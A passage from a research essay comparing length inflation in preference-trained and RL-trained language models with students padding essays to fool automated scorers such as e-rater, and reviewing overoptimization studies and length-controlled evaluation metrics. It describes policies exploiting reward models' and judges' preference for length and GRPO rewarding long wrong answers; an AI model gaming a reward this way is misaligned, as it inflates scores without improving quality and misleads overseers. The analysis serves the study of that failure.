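On the dialogues, responses grew to almost twice their original length within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The win rate, with GPT-4 as the judge, peaked at the same point. With further training, responses grew longer and the model diverged further from the starting model, but the win rate did not improve. Park and colleagues suspect that DPO quickly exploited GPT-4's preference for long text and then failed to learn anything subtler.

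Part of the explanation may lie in the form of the loss. A response's log probability is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so the reward that DPO implicitly assigns to a response is a sum as well:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

A response's implicit reward is $\beta$ times the sum of its tokens' log probability ratios between the trained model and the reference model, leaving out a term that depends only on the prompt. A longer response has more terms in this sum, so it can reach the same reward with a smaller change per token. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an implicit reward of 1 requires log ratios that sum to 10. A 200-token response reaches that sum if each token becomes about 5 percent more likely than under the reference model, while a 50-token response needs each token to become about 22 percent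 more likely.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that DPO overestimates the reward when the preferred response is longer and underestimates it when the preferred response is shorter. They conclude that long preferred responses dominate training. The algebra is less clear-cut, because DPO gives a pair less weight once its reward gap is large. An inflated gap should therefore reduce the pair's influence, although a longer response also contributes more tokens to the update.

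Lu and colleagues provide better evidence from an experiment with UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset. They took two subsets of 27,000 pairs each, one in which the preferred response was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. Before training, a 13-billion-parameter model averaged 49.7 on five benchmarks. DPO on the first subset raised that average to 51.0, while DPO on the second lowered it to 40.6. Pairs in which the shorter response is preferred may differ in other ways too, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the loss was at fault. But when they trained on the same short-preferred pairs with a loss that compares equal numbers of tokens from the two responses, the score was 49.7 again, so the pairs were evidently usable and the standard loss handled them badly.

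Park and colleagues instead attribute the problem to how the implicit reward behaves on text unlike the training data. The reward had little or no correlation with length on responses from the dataset, but length explained 30 to 46 percent of its variance on responses that the trained policy wrote. They conclude that DPO exploits its implicit reward outside the range of the data, much as a PPO policy exploits a reward model.

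Some of this contrast follows from the formula. When a policy writes its own text, the expected log ratio at each token is a KL divergence, which can't be negative. The sum therefore tends to increase with response length, even in a policy that doesn't favor longer responses. On dataset responses, the expected log ratio can be negative. Consistent with this explanation, the correlation also appeared in policies that Park and colleagues had trained with a length penalty, whose responses stayed close to their original length.

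The doubling doesn't depend on this analysis, and the stopping choices described earlier offer a simpler explanation. When the longer response is preferred, training makes the policy more likely to continue past the point where the shorter one ended and less likely to stop there. This change affects its responses to every prompt. PPO scores the text the policy then generates, but ordinary DPO training has no way to detect that responses have moved outside the range of the data.

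### Longer reasoning is a different case

Language models trained to reason also write more as training goes on, sometimes far more, but not necessarily because anyone judged longer responses to be better. Developers often train these models on problems with checkable answers, using a program that gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. There may be no reward model.

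By the covariance rule, a reward for correct answers still lengthens responses if longer attempts at the same question succeed more often, for example because they leave room to check a calculation. That growth would be useful. This explanation became popular because of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model whose responses grew steadily throughout training.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found a less flattering cause in the training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several responses to each question and gives each one an advantage, which is positive if its reward is above the group's average and negative if it is below. It then divides each response's contribution to the loss by the number of tokens in the response. Every token of response $i$ gets a weight of

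$$\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}$$

where $A_i$ is the advantage and $|o_i|$ the length. For a wrong answer with an advantage of −1, each token gets −0.01 if the response has 100 tokens but only −0.001 if it has 1,000. A policy that is going to be wrong can soften the penalty on each token by being wrong at length. Correct answers have the opposite incentive, because a short one gets more credit per token.

Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with and without this division by length. The corrected version also drops a second normalization, which gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard. In both versions, responses grew at first while the reward was rising. Under standard GRPO they kept growing after the reward leveled off, but under the corrected version they largely stopped. The correction made wrong answers substantially shorter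 without hurting accuracy. Dividing by length therefore explains most of the later growth but not the early growth. It is harder to say whether the early growth was useful reasoning. Liu and colleagues found more self-reflection in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses than in its base model's, but reflection did not necessarily go with higher accuracy.

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. Training with its simplified method produced longer outputs when the data included both correct and incorrect responses than when it included only correct ones.

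Researchers disagree about how much the division matters in practice. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) calls the division's effect on GRPO "not very significant", arguing that correct and incorrect responses roughly balance within each update. It reports a stronger effect in GSPO, a later algorithm that reweights whole responses instead of single tokens. It also points out that the division pushes a model that is mostly right toward short responses and one that is mostly wrong toward long ones.

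The direct measurements are small in scale. In *R²PO* (2026), 100 steps of GRPO left correct answers to grade-school math problems at 212 tokens, while incorrect ones grew from 281 to 295. Liu and colleagues predict this pattern, but the growth is only 5 percent, and the figures come from 100 test problems. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) also finds that incorrect responses tend to be longer than correct ones under GRPO. Harder questions alone could produce that gap, since models write more about them and get them wrong more often. *Sample More to Think Less* (2025) addresses this objection and concludes that verbosity, more than difficulty, drives the errors in very long responses. When its training filtered the sampled responses, for instance by learning only from the shortest 8 of 24, the share of responses with 20,000 or more tokens fell from 32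 to 22 percent, with only small losses in accuracy.

The two kinds of growth can also occur together. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of PPO and found that all of them divided the loss by response length, although PPO's formula doesn't include this division. One of the five was the library that Singhal and colleagues had used. If the library's 2023 version did the same, the division may have contributed to the growth they measured. It probably wasn't the main cause, because the harmlessness policy's responses didn't get longer, while those of the DPO policies, which were trained with a different loss, did.

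### Whether preference-trained models still grow longer

Preference training no longer usually lengthens the responses of recent open models. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports response lengths for twelve preference-training methods on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts. The study applied each method to two starting models, one with only supervised fine-tuning and one already tuned to follow instructions. For each model, ten of the twelve methods shortened responses.

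| | Fine-tuned model: tokens | Win rate | Instruction-tuned model: tokens | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before preference training | 1,254 | 9.9% | 580 | 37.6% |
| After DPO | 921 | 38.5% | 533 | 54.0% |
| After CPO | 1,588 | 36.0% | 631 | 52.1% |

(The win rates are against a 2023 version of GPT-4. CPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference model, and it was the only method that lengthened responses from both starting points.)

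DPO quadrupled the first model's win rate while shortening its responses by a quarter, so better scores don't require longer text. The starting lengths help explain why these results differ so much from the older ones, since a model whose responses are too long can improve by writing less. Park and colleagues trained on dialogues that averaged fewer than 80 tokens, while the fine-tuned model here began at 1,254 and rarely won.

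A model's earlier training also affects how much its responses grow. Lu and colleagues ran DPO on two models with the same UltraFeedback data. Response length rose from 262 tokens to 372 for Tulu 2, which had previously had only supervised fine-tuning, but barely changed for Llama 3 8B Instruct, from 421 to 422. Lu and colleagues attribute Llama's stability to Meta's earlier preference training. Some of the growth that researchers used to observe in their own experiments may therefore now happen during the developer's training, before outside researchers start measuring.

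Preference data still favor longer responses in many cases. *AMaPO* (2025) notes that preferred responses remain the longer ones in existing preference datasets, and finds that responses get longer if training continues on pairs the policy already ranks correctly. The source of the labels also affects length. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), DPO on preferences labeled by GPT-4o produced responses about 200 characters longer than DPO on pairs that simply favored the larger model's output. This compares two trained policies, so it doesn't show how much either policy's responses grew during training.

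Runaway growth still occurs. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) trained models to learn new facts from articles, using pairs in which the preferred answers were short and many rejected ones were long. With ordinary DPO, responses shrank to about 15 words, in line with the preferred answers. With a version designed to ignore these differences in style, responses grew to 200 words at its best point in training and 382 by the end. Between 3 and 14 percent of them exceeded 1,000 words, and in some of these the model gave its answer and then repeated one sentence until it reached the length limit. The paper identifies this growth as the extrapolation that Park and colleagues described.

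All of these measurements come from research experiments on open models. They don't show how much preference training lengthens the responses of large companies' commercial models, whose starting checkpoints and preference data outsiders can't examine.

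## Padding by test takers compared with optimization by training

A student who pads an essay and a training run that lengthens a policy's responses both raise a score by adding text. ETS published an experiment on padding in 2001, more than twenty years before researchers measured length exploitation in language models.

### Essays written to fool e-rater

In *Stumping e-rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues invited people to trick an early version of e-rater. The 27 writers included linguistics professors, students and ETS writing assessment specialists. They received a description of how e-rater worked, including the cue words it searched for, and wrote essays on GRE topics that they expected it to score too high or too low. Two trained readers also scored the essays without knowing what each writer intended.

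Raising the score was much easier than lowering it. Of the 30 essays meant to score too high, e-rater scored 26 higher than the human readers did, eight of them by two or more points on a six-point scale. Of the 24 meant to score too low, it scored only 10 lower than the readers did and the other 14 at least as high, so it may tend to score unusual essays high in general. That tendency would explain some of the writers' success in raising scores.

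The two strategies that produced the largest gaps between e-rater's scores and the readers' scores relied on length. One was to repeat the same paragraphs several times. The other was to repeat one paragraph with a reworded opening, a few substituted words and the remaining sentences reordered. NCTE, an American association of English teachers, notes that some essays with whole paragraphs repeated got a 6 from e-rater and very low scores from the readers. Other writers succeeded by rambling or arguing badly with relevant vocabulary and complex sentences, so length was not e-rater's only weakness.

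Across all 63 essays, the readers' scores correlated at 0.82 with each other but at only 0.42 and 0.37 with e-rater's. On ordinary GRE essays, Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani (2010) found correlations of 0.76 to 0.80 between a later version of e-rater and a human rater. Because the versions differ, we can't attribute the whole gap to the writers' tricks. Still, high agreement on essays written in good faith doesn't guarantee agreement on essays written to trick the scorer.

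### Simulated padding

Higgins and Heilman (2014), in *Managing What We Can Measure*, used a program to imitate test takers' tricks. It lengthened real answers to short-answer questions, added words from the question, or added general academic vocabulary. Three open-source engines that had done best in a public competition scored the answers before and after these changes. Susceptibility varied greatly from engine to engine, and Higgins and Heilman concluded that one can't estimate it from an engine's design alone.

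An ETS patent, Higgins, Bejar and colleagues (2019), in *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines*, appears to describe the same experiment and gives some figures. It defines the gain from a strategy $s$ as the average change in score over $N$ responses:

$$\text{lift} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\text{Score}(s(R_i)) - \text{Score}(R_i)\big]$$

When $s$ repeats the response, the lift directly estimates length bias, since repetition doesn't make an answer better. Two extra copies raised the most vulnerable engine's scores by 0.18 points on average, and the other two engines' scores by less. All three engines gave some credit for random words from the question.

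The program also tried all 54 combinations of three levels of repetition, three amounts of question vocabulary and six amounts of academic vocabulary. On four of the ten questions, the best combination raised the most vulnerable engine's scores by more than a point on average. Repetition alone therefore gained little in this experiment, and the large gains required searching over combinations. The answers were short, so these figures may not apply to essays.

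### BABEL

The best-known attack on essay scorers is the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language (BABEL) Generator, which Perelman and three undergraduates built in 2014. It turns up to three keywords into grammatical but meaningless paragraphs full of rare words. Perelman (2020) reports in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that the generator's output got high scores from all four scoring engines the team could access.

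BABEL wrote about 500 words at a time because some engines accepted no more. E-rater accepted up to 1,000, so Perelman made longer essays by generating two from the same keywords and shuffling their paragraphs together. He submitted them to a practice website where ETS sold e-rater scores for GRE essays. His *BABEL Generator* lists the word counts and scores of 38 essays, which fall into three groups.

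| Length in words | Essays scoring 4 | Essays scoring 5 | Essays scoring 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 481–536 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 558–858 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 896–998 | 0 | 12 | 16 |

Word count and score correlate at 0.74 in these data, and doubling a 500-word essay raised its score by one or two points. One program wrote all the essays and none of them made sense, so the correlation can't be explained by better writers writing more, as it could be with student essays. The table is unusually clear evidence that e-rater gave credit for length itself, or for the extra paragraphs that came with it.

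The table doesn't show why 500 words of nonsense got a 4. Rare words may have contributed, but every BABEL essay was full of them, so there are no essays without them for comparison. Other evidence on rare words is mixed. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) describes an ETS experiment that replaced up to 5 percent of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. Between 80 and 90 percent of the essays kept the same e-rater score. Perelman objects that 5 percent is only ten words in a 200-word essay.

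Neural scorers can behave differently. Parekh, Singla and colleagues (2020) analyzed two of them in *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!* and found that obscure words such as "legerdemain" lowered the score. One scorer seemed to rely on only the first few lines of an essay. If so, padding at the end would gain a student little, although adding false statements could still raise the score.

### Flags, word limits and human raters

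After the 2001 study, according to Powers and colleagues, ETS added flags to e-rater that sent repetitive essays to human raters without a machine score. ETS calls these flags advisories. Other advisories mark essays that are off topic, copy the question, have an unusual structure, or are too short or too long. Zhang, Chen and Ruan (2016), in *Evaluating the Advisory Flags and Machine Scoring Difficulty*, found that some flags were more consistent than others in identifying responses that e-rater and human raters would score differently.

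A word limit is a crude defense against padding, because good essays are often long. E-rater's limit used to be 800 words. When Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2012) evaluated e-rater for the GRE, most of the essays flagged as too long had between 800 and 1,000 words. Among these, 35 percent of the issue essays and 74 percent of the argument essays had the top score of 6. ETS raised the limit to 1,000. The one BABEL essay that exceeded the new limit, at 1,071 words, got no score.

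Cahill and colleagues at ETS also trained a classifier to detect BABEL essays, and it separated them from genuine ones with 100 percent accuracy. It flagged only 76 of 434,656 real submissions, and human raters had already given all 76 the lowest score or judged them unscorable. Perelman replies that the problem doesn't arise in practice, since students can't run BABEL during an exam. They can memorize rare words and inflate their sentences, but he expects the classifier to miss that. Cahill and colleagues also consider it unlikely that a student would write anything so incoherent, and they began work on a more general measure of whether an essay's words belong together.

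The strongest safeguard is a human reader. Ramineni and colleagues recommended that a human score every GRE essay and that e-rater only be used to check that score. If the two scores differ by more than half a point, a second human scores the essay and ETS averages the two human scores. An essay therefore gains nothing from an inflated e-rater score if the first human scores it accurately. The safeguard is expensive because Ramineni and colleagues expected 41 percent of issue essays and 47 percent of argument essays to need a second human.

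According to an ETS web page that Perelman quotes, by 2020 the final score was the average of the human and e-rater scores when the two closely agreed. He concludes that e-rater accounts for half the score. But if "closely" still meant within half a point, e-rater could move the final score at most a quarter of a point from the human score. Test takers could gain more than that from padding only if it also impressed the human rater.

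### Whether students write longer because of scoring

Perelman argues that test preparation companies know what e-rater rewards and coach students to provide it. The argument is plausible, but he gives no measurements of essay length with and without coaching. Direct evidence would require comparing similar students who had been told different things about how their essays would be scored, or comparing essay lengths before and after a change in scoring. None of the experiments described so far made either comparison. They show that padding can raise a score, but they don't measure how often students pad.

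There is better evidence that students memorize stock text. On GRE issue essays, e-rater's scores for test takers in China were as much as 0.60 standard deviations higher than human scores. ETS researchers suggested, but did not establish, that coaching schools there might teach students to memorize long passages, which e-rater would score highly for grammar and structure while human raters noticed that they were off topic. Coaching also predates automated scoring. In 1983 an English professor described a batch of placement essays at Brooklyn College that all used the same connecting words in the same order, paragraph after paragraph.

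*Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that test takers adapt to a scorer. It describes a detector that the education company Pearson uses on its English test to find templates, which are memorized essays with gaps for the topic. One template from the web has more than 200 words and only four gaps, so it supplies length as well as advanced vocabulary and connecting phrases.

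The detector slides a short window along the response and looks for near matches with known templates and the question. It then counts the words that match neither, and a classifier uses such counts to decide whether the response is heavily templated. On 106 test responses, it caught 32 of the 55 that human experts labeled as heavily templated and wrongly flagged none of the other 51. With so few responses, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 6 percent.

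After Pearson released the detector, the share of responses it flagged fell steadily as forums and influencers told people that the "algorithm had changed" and test takers switched to new templates. Detections spiked after each update, then declined again. Samant and colleagues also saw advice improve, with more videos telling viewers to address the question and write correct English. This is evidence that test takers adapted to a scoring system, but it concerns stock text, and Pearson didn't report whether responses got longer.

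### From essay scorers to reward models

The argument for treating the two cases alike is that developers fit both kinds of scorer to human judgments that correlate with length, so both give longer text more credit than its quality warrants. On this argument, since text is easy to lengthen, anyone who optimizes the score will lengthen it, and the score will stop reflecting quality.

Human judgments correlate with length in both fields, but much more strongly for essays. The College Board's figure for the SAT is a correlation of 0.62, which means that the longer of two essays gets the higher score about 71 percent of the time if length and score both have a bell-shaped distribution. In the three preference datasets Singhal and colleagues used, the longer response won between 56 and 63 percent of comparisons. Both fields have exceptions. Human scores in the ELLIPSE essays correlated with length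 at only 0.18, and a reward model trained on Anthropic's harmlessness judgments slightly favored short responses.

The premise that scorers give too much credit for length is harder to establish. BABEL and the repeated paragraphs show that e-rater did so for bad text, and there is some evidence that it did for ordinary essays too. Barkaoui and Woodworth cite a 2018 study in which e-rater seemed to overvalue organization and development compared with human raters, and together those two features approximate word count. However, the College Board's multiple-choice results suggest that SAT raters, at least, gave little excess credit. For reward models, the high length correlations from 2023 support the premise, while the rewriting experiment by Reber and colleagues and the tests of newer models by Fein and colleagues count against it. The premise was probably true of many reward models in 2023,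 but one can't assume it holds for a current model without testing.

Adding length is harder for a student than for a policy. BABEL's top-scoring essays averaged 975 words. The GRE allowed 30 minutes per essay when Perelman wrote, so a student would have to type about 33 words a minute, without stopping to think, to match that length. SAT writers, working by hand, averaged about 12. Padding also leaves a student less time for ideas and corrections. Copying and pasting a paragraph would be much faster where the software allows it, but it is also the easiest kind of padding to flag. A policy can write twice as much without having less time for each sentence. The extra text uses more of the developer's computation and the user's reading time, but the reward doesn't account for either unless someone includes them.

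In the 2001 experiment, writers who had a description of the scoring engine tried to fool it, and its scores agreed poorly with those of human readers. This supports the claim that optimization makes the score a worse measure of quality, at least for essays written to fool the scorer. Less aggressive optimization, or optimization against a scorer that measures quality fairly well, may improve both the score and the quality. Coaching a student to add a relevant example raises both, as did some of the extra text that PPO produced.

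### How hard each side searches

A student gets scores for only a few essays, whereas in a typical PPO run by Singhal and colleagues, the same reward model scored roughly 10,000 to 13,000 of the policy's responses. PPO requires no information about how the reward model works. With enough scores, it can identify the changes that raise them and keep those changes.

Students can know more about the scorer than a policy does. ETS published e-rater's features, and Perelman's team designed BABEL largely from that description. Anyone could also pay to submit practice essays to the website the team used and see e-rater's scores. But a single student lacks the patience and money for thousands of trials.

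A test preparation industry can do some of the searching instead. Its customers take the test many times between them, and it passes on whatever seems to work. Pearson's data show this pattern, with people abandoning old templates as soon as word spread that the templates had stopped working. This collective search is slow, and the advice gets distorted as it spreads, but unlike a single student's search, it doesn't stop after one exam. A training run is much faster, and all of its improvements go into one policy, which applies them to every prompt.

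The two settings also limit length differently. An exam's time limit restricts how much a test taker can write, and padding uses some of that time. The KL term in RLHF doesn't cap length, and it may subtract very little reward when a response doubles in length. The closest equivalent to the exam's time limit in training is the token limit, and responses in the Stack experiment grew until they reached it.

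The two settings also differ in when people check the writing. On the GRE, a trained person reads every essay. In RLHF, people label comparisons to train the reward model, which then scores the policy's responses without human review. A person may evaluate the finished policy, but by then training has already reinforced the padding.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms: regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial.

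Regressional Goodhart occurs even when no one pads. If a score is quality plus some error, the highest of several scores tends to include a favorable error. Suppose a student takes a test three times and reports the best result, and that score and quality correlate at 0.6 across the student's essays. On average, the best score will be about 0.85 standard deviations above the student's mean, but the quality of that essay will be only about 0.51 above. The score therefore exaggerates a real improvement. Selecting the best of several responses with a reward model has the same effect.

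Padding is a case of causal Goodhart. Length and quality may be correlated because knowledgeable, fluent writers write longer and better essays. Padding an essay makes it longer without making the writer more knowledgeable or fluent. BABEL's long essays fit this description well. Their lengths weren't unusual, since many real essays of 800 to 1,000 words had earned top scores from human raters, but they weren't products of the knowledge and fluency that may have made the real essays long.

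Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes a feature into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Added detail may improve a response up to 200 words but bore the reader after 600, and a reward model trained on few 600-word responses can't learn this. Time and word limits keep students' essays within a familiar range of lengths, but policies can move outside it. In DPO experiments by Park and colleagues, responses grew to about twice the average length of those in the data.

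Adversarial Goodhart requires someone with different goals who acts on knowledge of the measure. The writers who set out to fool e-rater did this by invitation, and people who memorize templates do it for a better score. Ordinary preference training doesn't require anything similar. A policy's outputs can get longer without the policy representing the reward model or intending to deceive it, because updates favor whatever scored well. It is therefore misleading to say that such a policy games the scorer as a coached student does, even if the text looks the same.

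### How quality changes as optimization continues

Under regressional Goodhart with well-behaved errors, more optimization raises quality less than it raises the score, but does not lower it. Finding out whether quality eventually falls requires measuring it throughout training, and collecting enough human judgments for that is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as true quality. They used it to label comparisons and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

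The proxy score kept rising with optimization, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues measured optimization by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and found that two simple formulas fitted the gold score, measured from its starting value:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

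The first formula applies to best-of-$n$ sampling, which keeps the response with the highest proxy score out of $n$ samples, and the second applies to reinforcement learning. In both, $\alpha$ describes the initial gain and $\beta$ how quickly it shrinks, with different values for each method. The peak is where the derivative is zero. For best-of-$n$, the gain falls to zero at twice the distance of the peak, or four times its KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, it falls to zero at about 2.7 times the distance, or 7.4 times the divergence. The decline after the peak is therefore gradual, and a developer who watches only the proxy score gets no warning of it.

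Gao and colleagues found that larger proxy models lost less of the gold score. The KL penalty let a policy reach a higher proxy score at a given divergence but didn't measurably improve the gold score there, so it acted much like early stopping. Gao and colleagues caution that the KL result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, the KL penalty limits how far a policy moves from its starting point but does little to separate useful length from padding.

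Gao and colleagues use response length to illustrate both causal and extremal Goodhart, and attribute the fall in gold score mainly to the extremal kind. They didn't expect adversarial effects because they judged their models incapable of such strategies, an assessment that applies to models of 2022. The experiment can't show how much of the decline came from length. It may also understate the problem, since any length bias the gold model learned from people would count as quality. If a proxy copied this bias exactly, a policy trained against it could lengthen its responses indefinitely and the gold score would keep rising.

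Later work found the same rise and fall in other settings. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced it with smaller open models, including runs in which they made a quarter of the labels wrong. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO and two related methods to train models to summarize Reddit posts, and used GPT-4 to judge the summaries. Win rates again rose and then fell as the policies moved away from their starting point, often within the first pass through the data.

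No comparable curve exists for students. To draw one, researchers would have to coach a group against an essay scorer for months, have independent readers grade the essays at each stage, and compare the two sets of scores. The fall in agreement that Powers and colleagues observed in 2001 is only one point on such a curve, and it comes from experts who were trying to make the scorer fail.

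## Length-controlled metrics for automated judges

Developers can tell that training has stopped improving a policy only if their evaluation doesn't share the reward model's errors. Many rely on an automated judge. If the judge also favors length, a policy that has only learned to write longer responses will appear to have improved.

AlpacaEval, a benchmark from 2023, shows how large length bias can be. For each of 805 instructions, a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that the tested model's response is better than one from a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) compared the baseline model with itself, changing only its prompt. The model's win rate against its own ordinary responses was 22.9 percent when it was told to be as concise as possible and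 64.3 percent when it was told to give as much detail as possible.

AlpacaEval's developers originally did not control for length because their data showed similar biases in people. After AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, it turned out that longer responses could raise a model's score more than they probably would have with human judges.

### How much newer judges favor length

Two studies from 2026 reach very different results on length bias in automated judges. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, using 2,391 response pairs with expert human labels. For each judge, it correlated the difference in length between the two responses with the verdict. Every correlation was below 0.011, including those for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both released in 2026.

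*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on 50 pairs of responses. In each pair, one response was about 2.8 times as long as the other but was supposed to be no better. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer response minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. An unbiased judge would call every pair a tie and score zero.

| Judge | Bias toward the longer response |
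| --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

With 50 pairs, the margin of error can reach 0.28 either way, so only the figures for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are clearly different from zero. But Norman and colleagues also tested those two judges and found correlations of 0.001 and 0.003.

The two studies measure different things. As with reward models, a correlation near zero across ordinary pairs doesn't rule out that judges reward padding. Soumik's pairs come closer to holding quality fixed, so they are better evidence of length bias, although some of the added text may have been useful. Norman and colleagues also used only one set of judging instructions, and others might produce a larger effect.

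Another way to measure the bias is to compare a judge's accuracy on pairs where the better answer is longer with its accuracy on pairs where it is shorter. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) does this for judges of answers about images. If better answers were usually longer, a perfect judge's verdicts would correlate with length, but its accuracy would be the same on both kinds of pairs.

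### The AlpacaEval regression

Length control tries to remove the effect of length from the score without changing the judge. Dubois and colleagues ask what a model's win rate would be if its responses were as long as the baseline's. They begin by fitting a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preferences:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\!\left( (\theta_m - \theta_b) + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x \right)$$

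The subscript $m$ is the tested model and $b$ is the baseline. The $\theta$ term is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline. In the second term, $\ell_m - \ell_b$ is the difference in length between the two responses, $s$ is the standard deviation of such differences, and $\phi$ is the weight on length. The function tanh levels off at 1, so a response three standard deviations longer than the baseline's gets hardly more credit than one that is two standard deviations longer. The last term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others, where $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$.

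Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulty of each instruction from all the models on the leaderboard. They fit the other coefficients separately for each model, so that adding a new model doesn't change the scores of existing ones. They then set the length term to zero, compute the probability of a win on each instruction, and average the results. A model compared with itself still gets a win rate of 50 percent, and swapping the two models still turns a win rate of 60 percent into 40 percent.

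Suppose a model has a $\theta$ advantage of −0.4, so it is somewhat worse than the baseline, and a length weight of 0.8. On instruction A its response is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and on instruction B it is two standard deviations longer. The instruction term is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. (All of these numbers are invented.)

| | Model term | Length term | Instruction term | Win probability | With length term at zero |
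| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction A | −0.4 | +0.61 | +0.5 | 67% | 52% |
| Instruction B | −0.4 | +0.77 | −0.5 | 47% | 29% |
| Average | | | | 57% | 41% |

Before length control, the model seems to beat the baseline. Afterwards it loses more often than it wins.

The regression estimates $\phi$ from a single model's results by checking whether the model wins more often on instructions where its response is especially long compared with the baseline's. If a model's responses are far longer on every instruction, the tanh function is close to 1 throughout, and the regression can't separate an advantage in length from an advantage in quality. Because the fitting procedure discourages large values of $\phi$, most of the advantage would go to the model term, where length control doesn't remove it. The method should therefore work better on a model that is sometimes verbose than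 on one that always is.

### What the control changed

Dubois and colleagues gave several models the same concise and verbose instructions. Each cell shows the win rate before and after length control.

| Model | Concise prompt | Standard prompt | Verbose prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
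| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 → 15.8 | 9.2 → 19.3 | 12.8 → 22.0 |

Controlling for length shrinks GPT-4 Turbo's win-rate gap between concise and verbose responses from 41 points to 10. Mixtral's gap almost disappears, Claude 2.1's falls only from 15 points to 12, and GPT-3.5's grows slightly. GPT-3.5's gap still shrinks in relative terms, since its verbose responses won 1.7 times as often as its concise ones before the control and 1.4 times as often after it. Some of the remaining gap may reflect real differences in quality, since a model told to be brief may leave out something useful.

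Controlling for length also brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better response. Across 38 models, the rank correlation between the two leaderboards rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

Models with short responses gained most from length control. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose responses were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose from a win rate of 15.8 percent to 30.2 percent and climbed 20 places. The largest falls in rank were among open models trained with RLHF. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited the judge's length bias.

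Chatbot Arena is an imperfect standard for this purpose because its voters may also favor length. If they do, a metric would match Arena best by removing only the part of the judge's length preference that exceeds the voters'. The higher correlation is evidence that the judge favored length more than Arena's voters did, but it doesn't establish how much credit length should get.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

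LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applies a similar correction to the human votes. LMSYS, the research group that ran Chatbot Arena, ranked models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model in which each language model has a strength $\beta$. Style control adds terms for the differences between the two responses:

$$\log \frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_{\text{length}} + \gamma_2 z_{\text{lists}} + \gamma_3 z_{\text{headers}} + \gamma_4 z_{\text{bold}}$$

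Each $z$ is a difference divided by a total. For length, it is the difference in tokens divided by the combined length of the two responses, so a gap of 20 tokens gives 0.33 for responses of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 for responses of 500 and 520. LMSYS then normalizes this ratio. The fitted strengths describe how the models compare when length and formatting are held constant.

Length had a coefficient of 0.249, and none of the three formatting features exceeded 0.031. If the normalization gives each feature a standard deviation of 1, a response that is one standard deviation longer wins about 56 percent of the time against a response from an equally strong model. This advantage is small in a single vote, but a model that has it in most of its votes can gain several places in the ranking.

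| Model | Rank without control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
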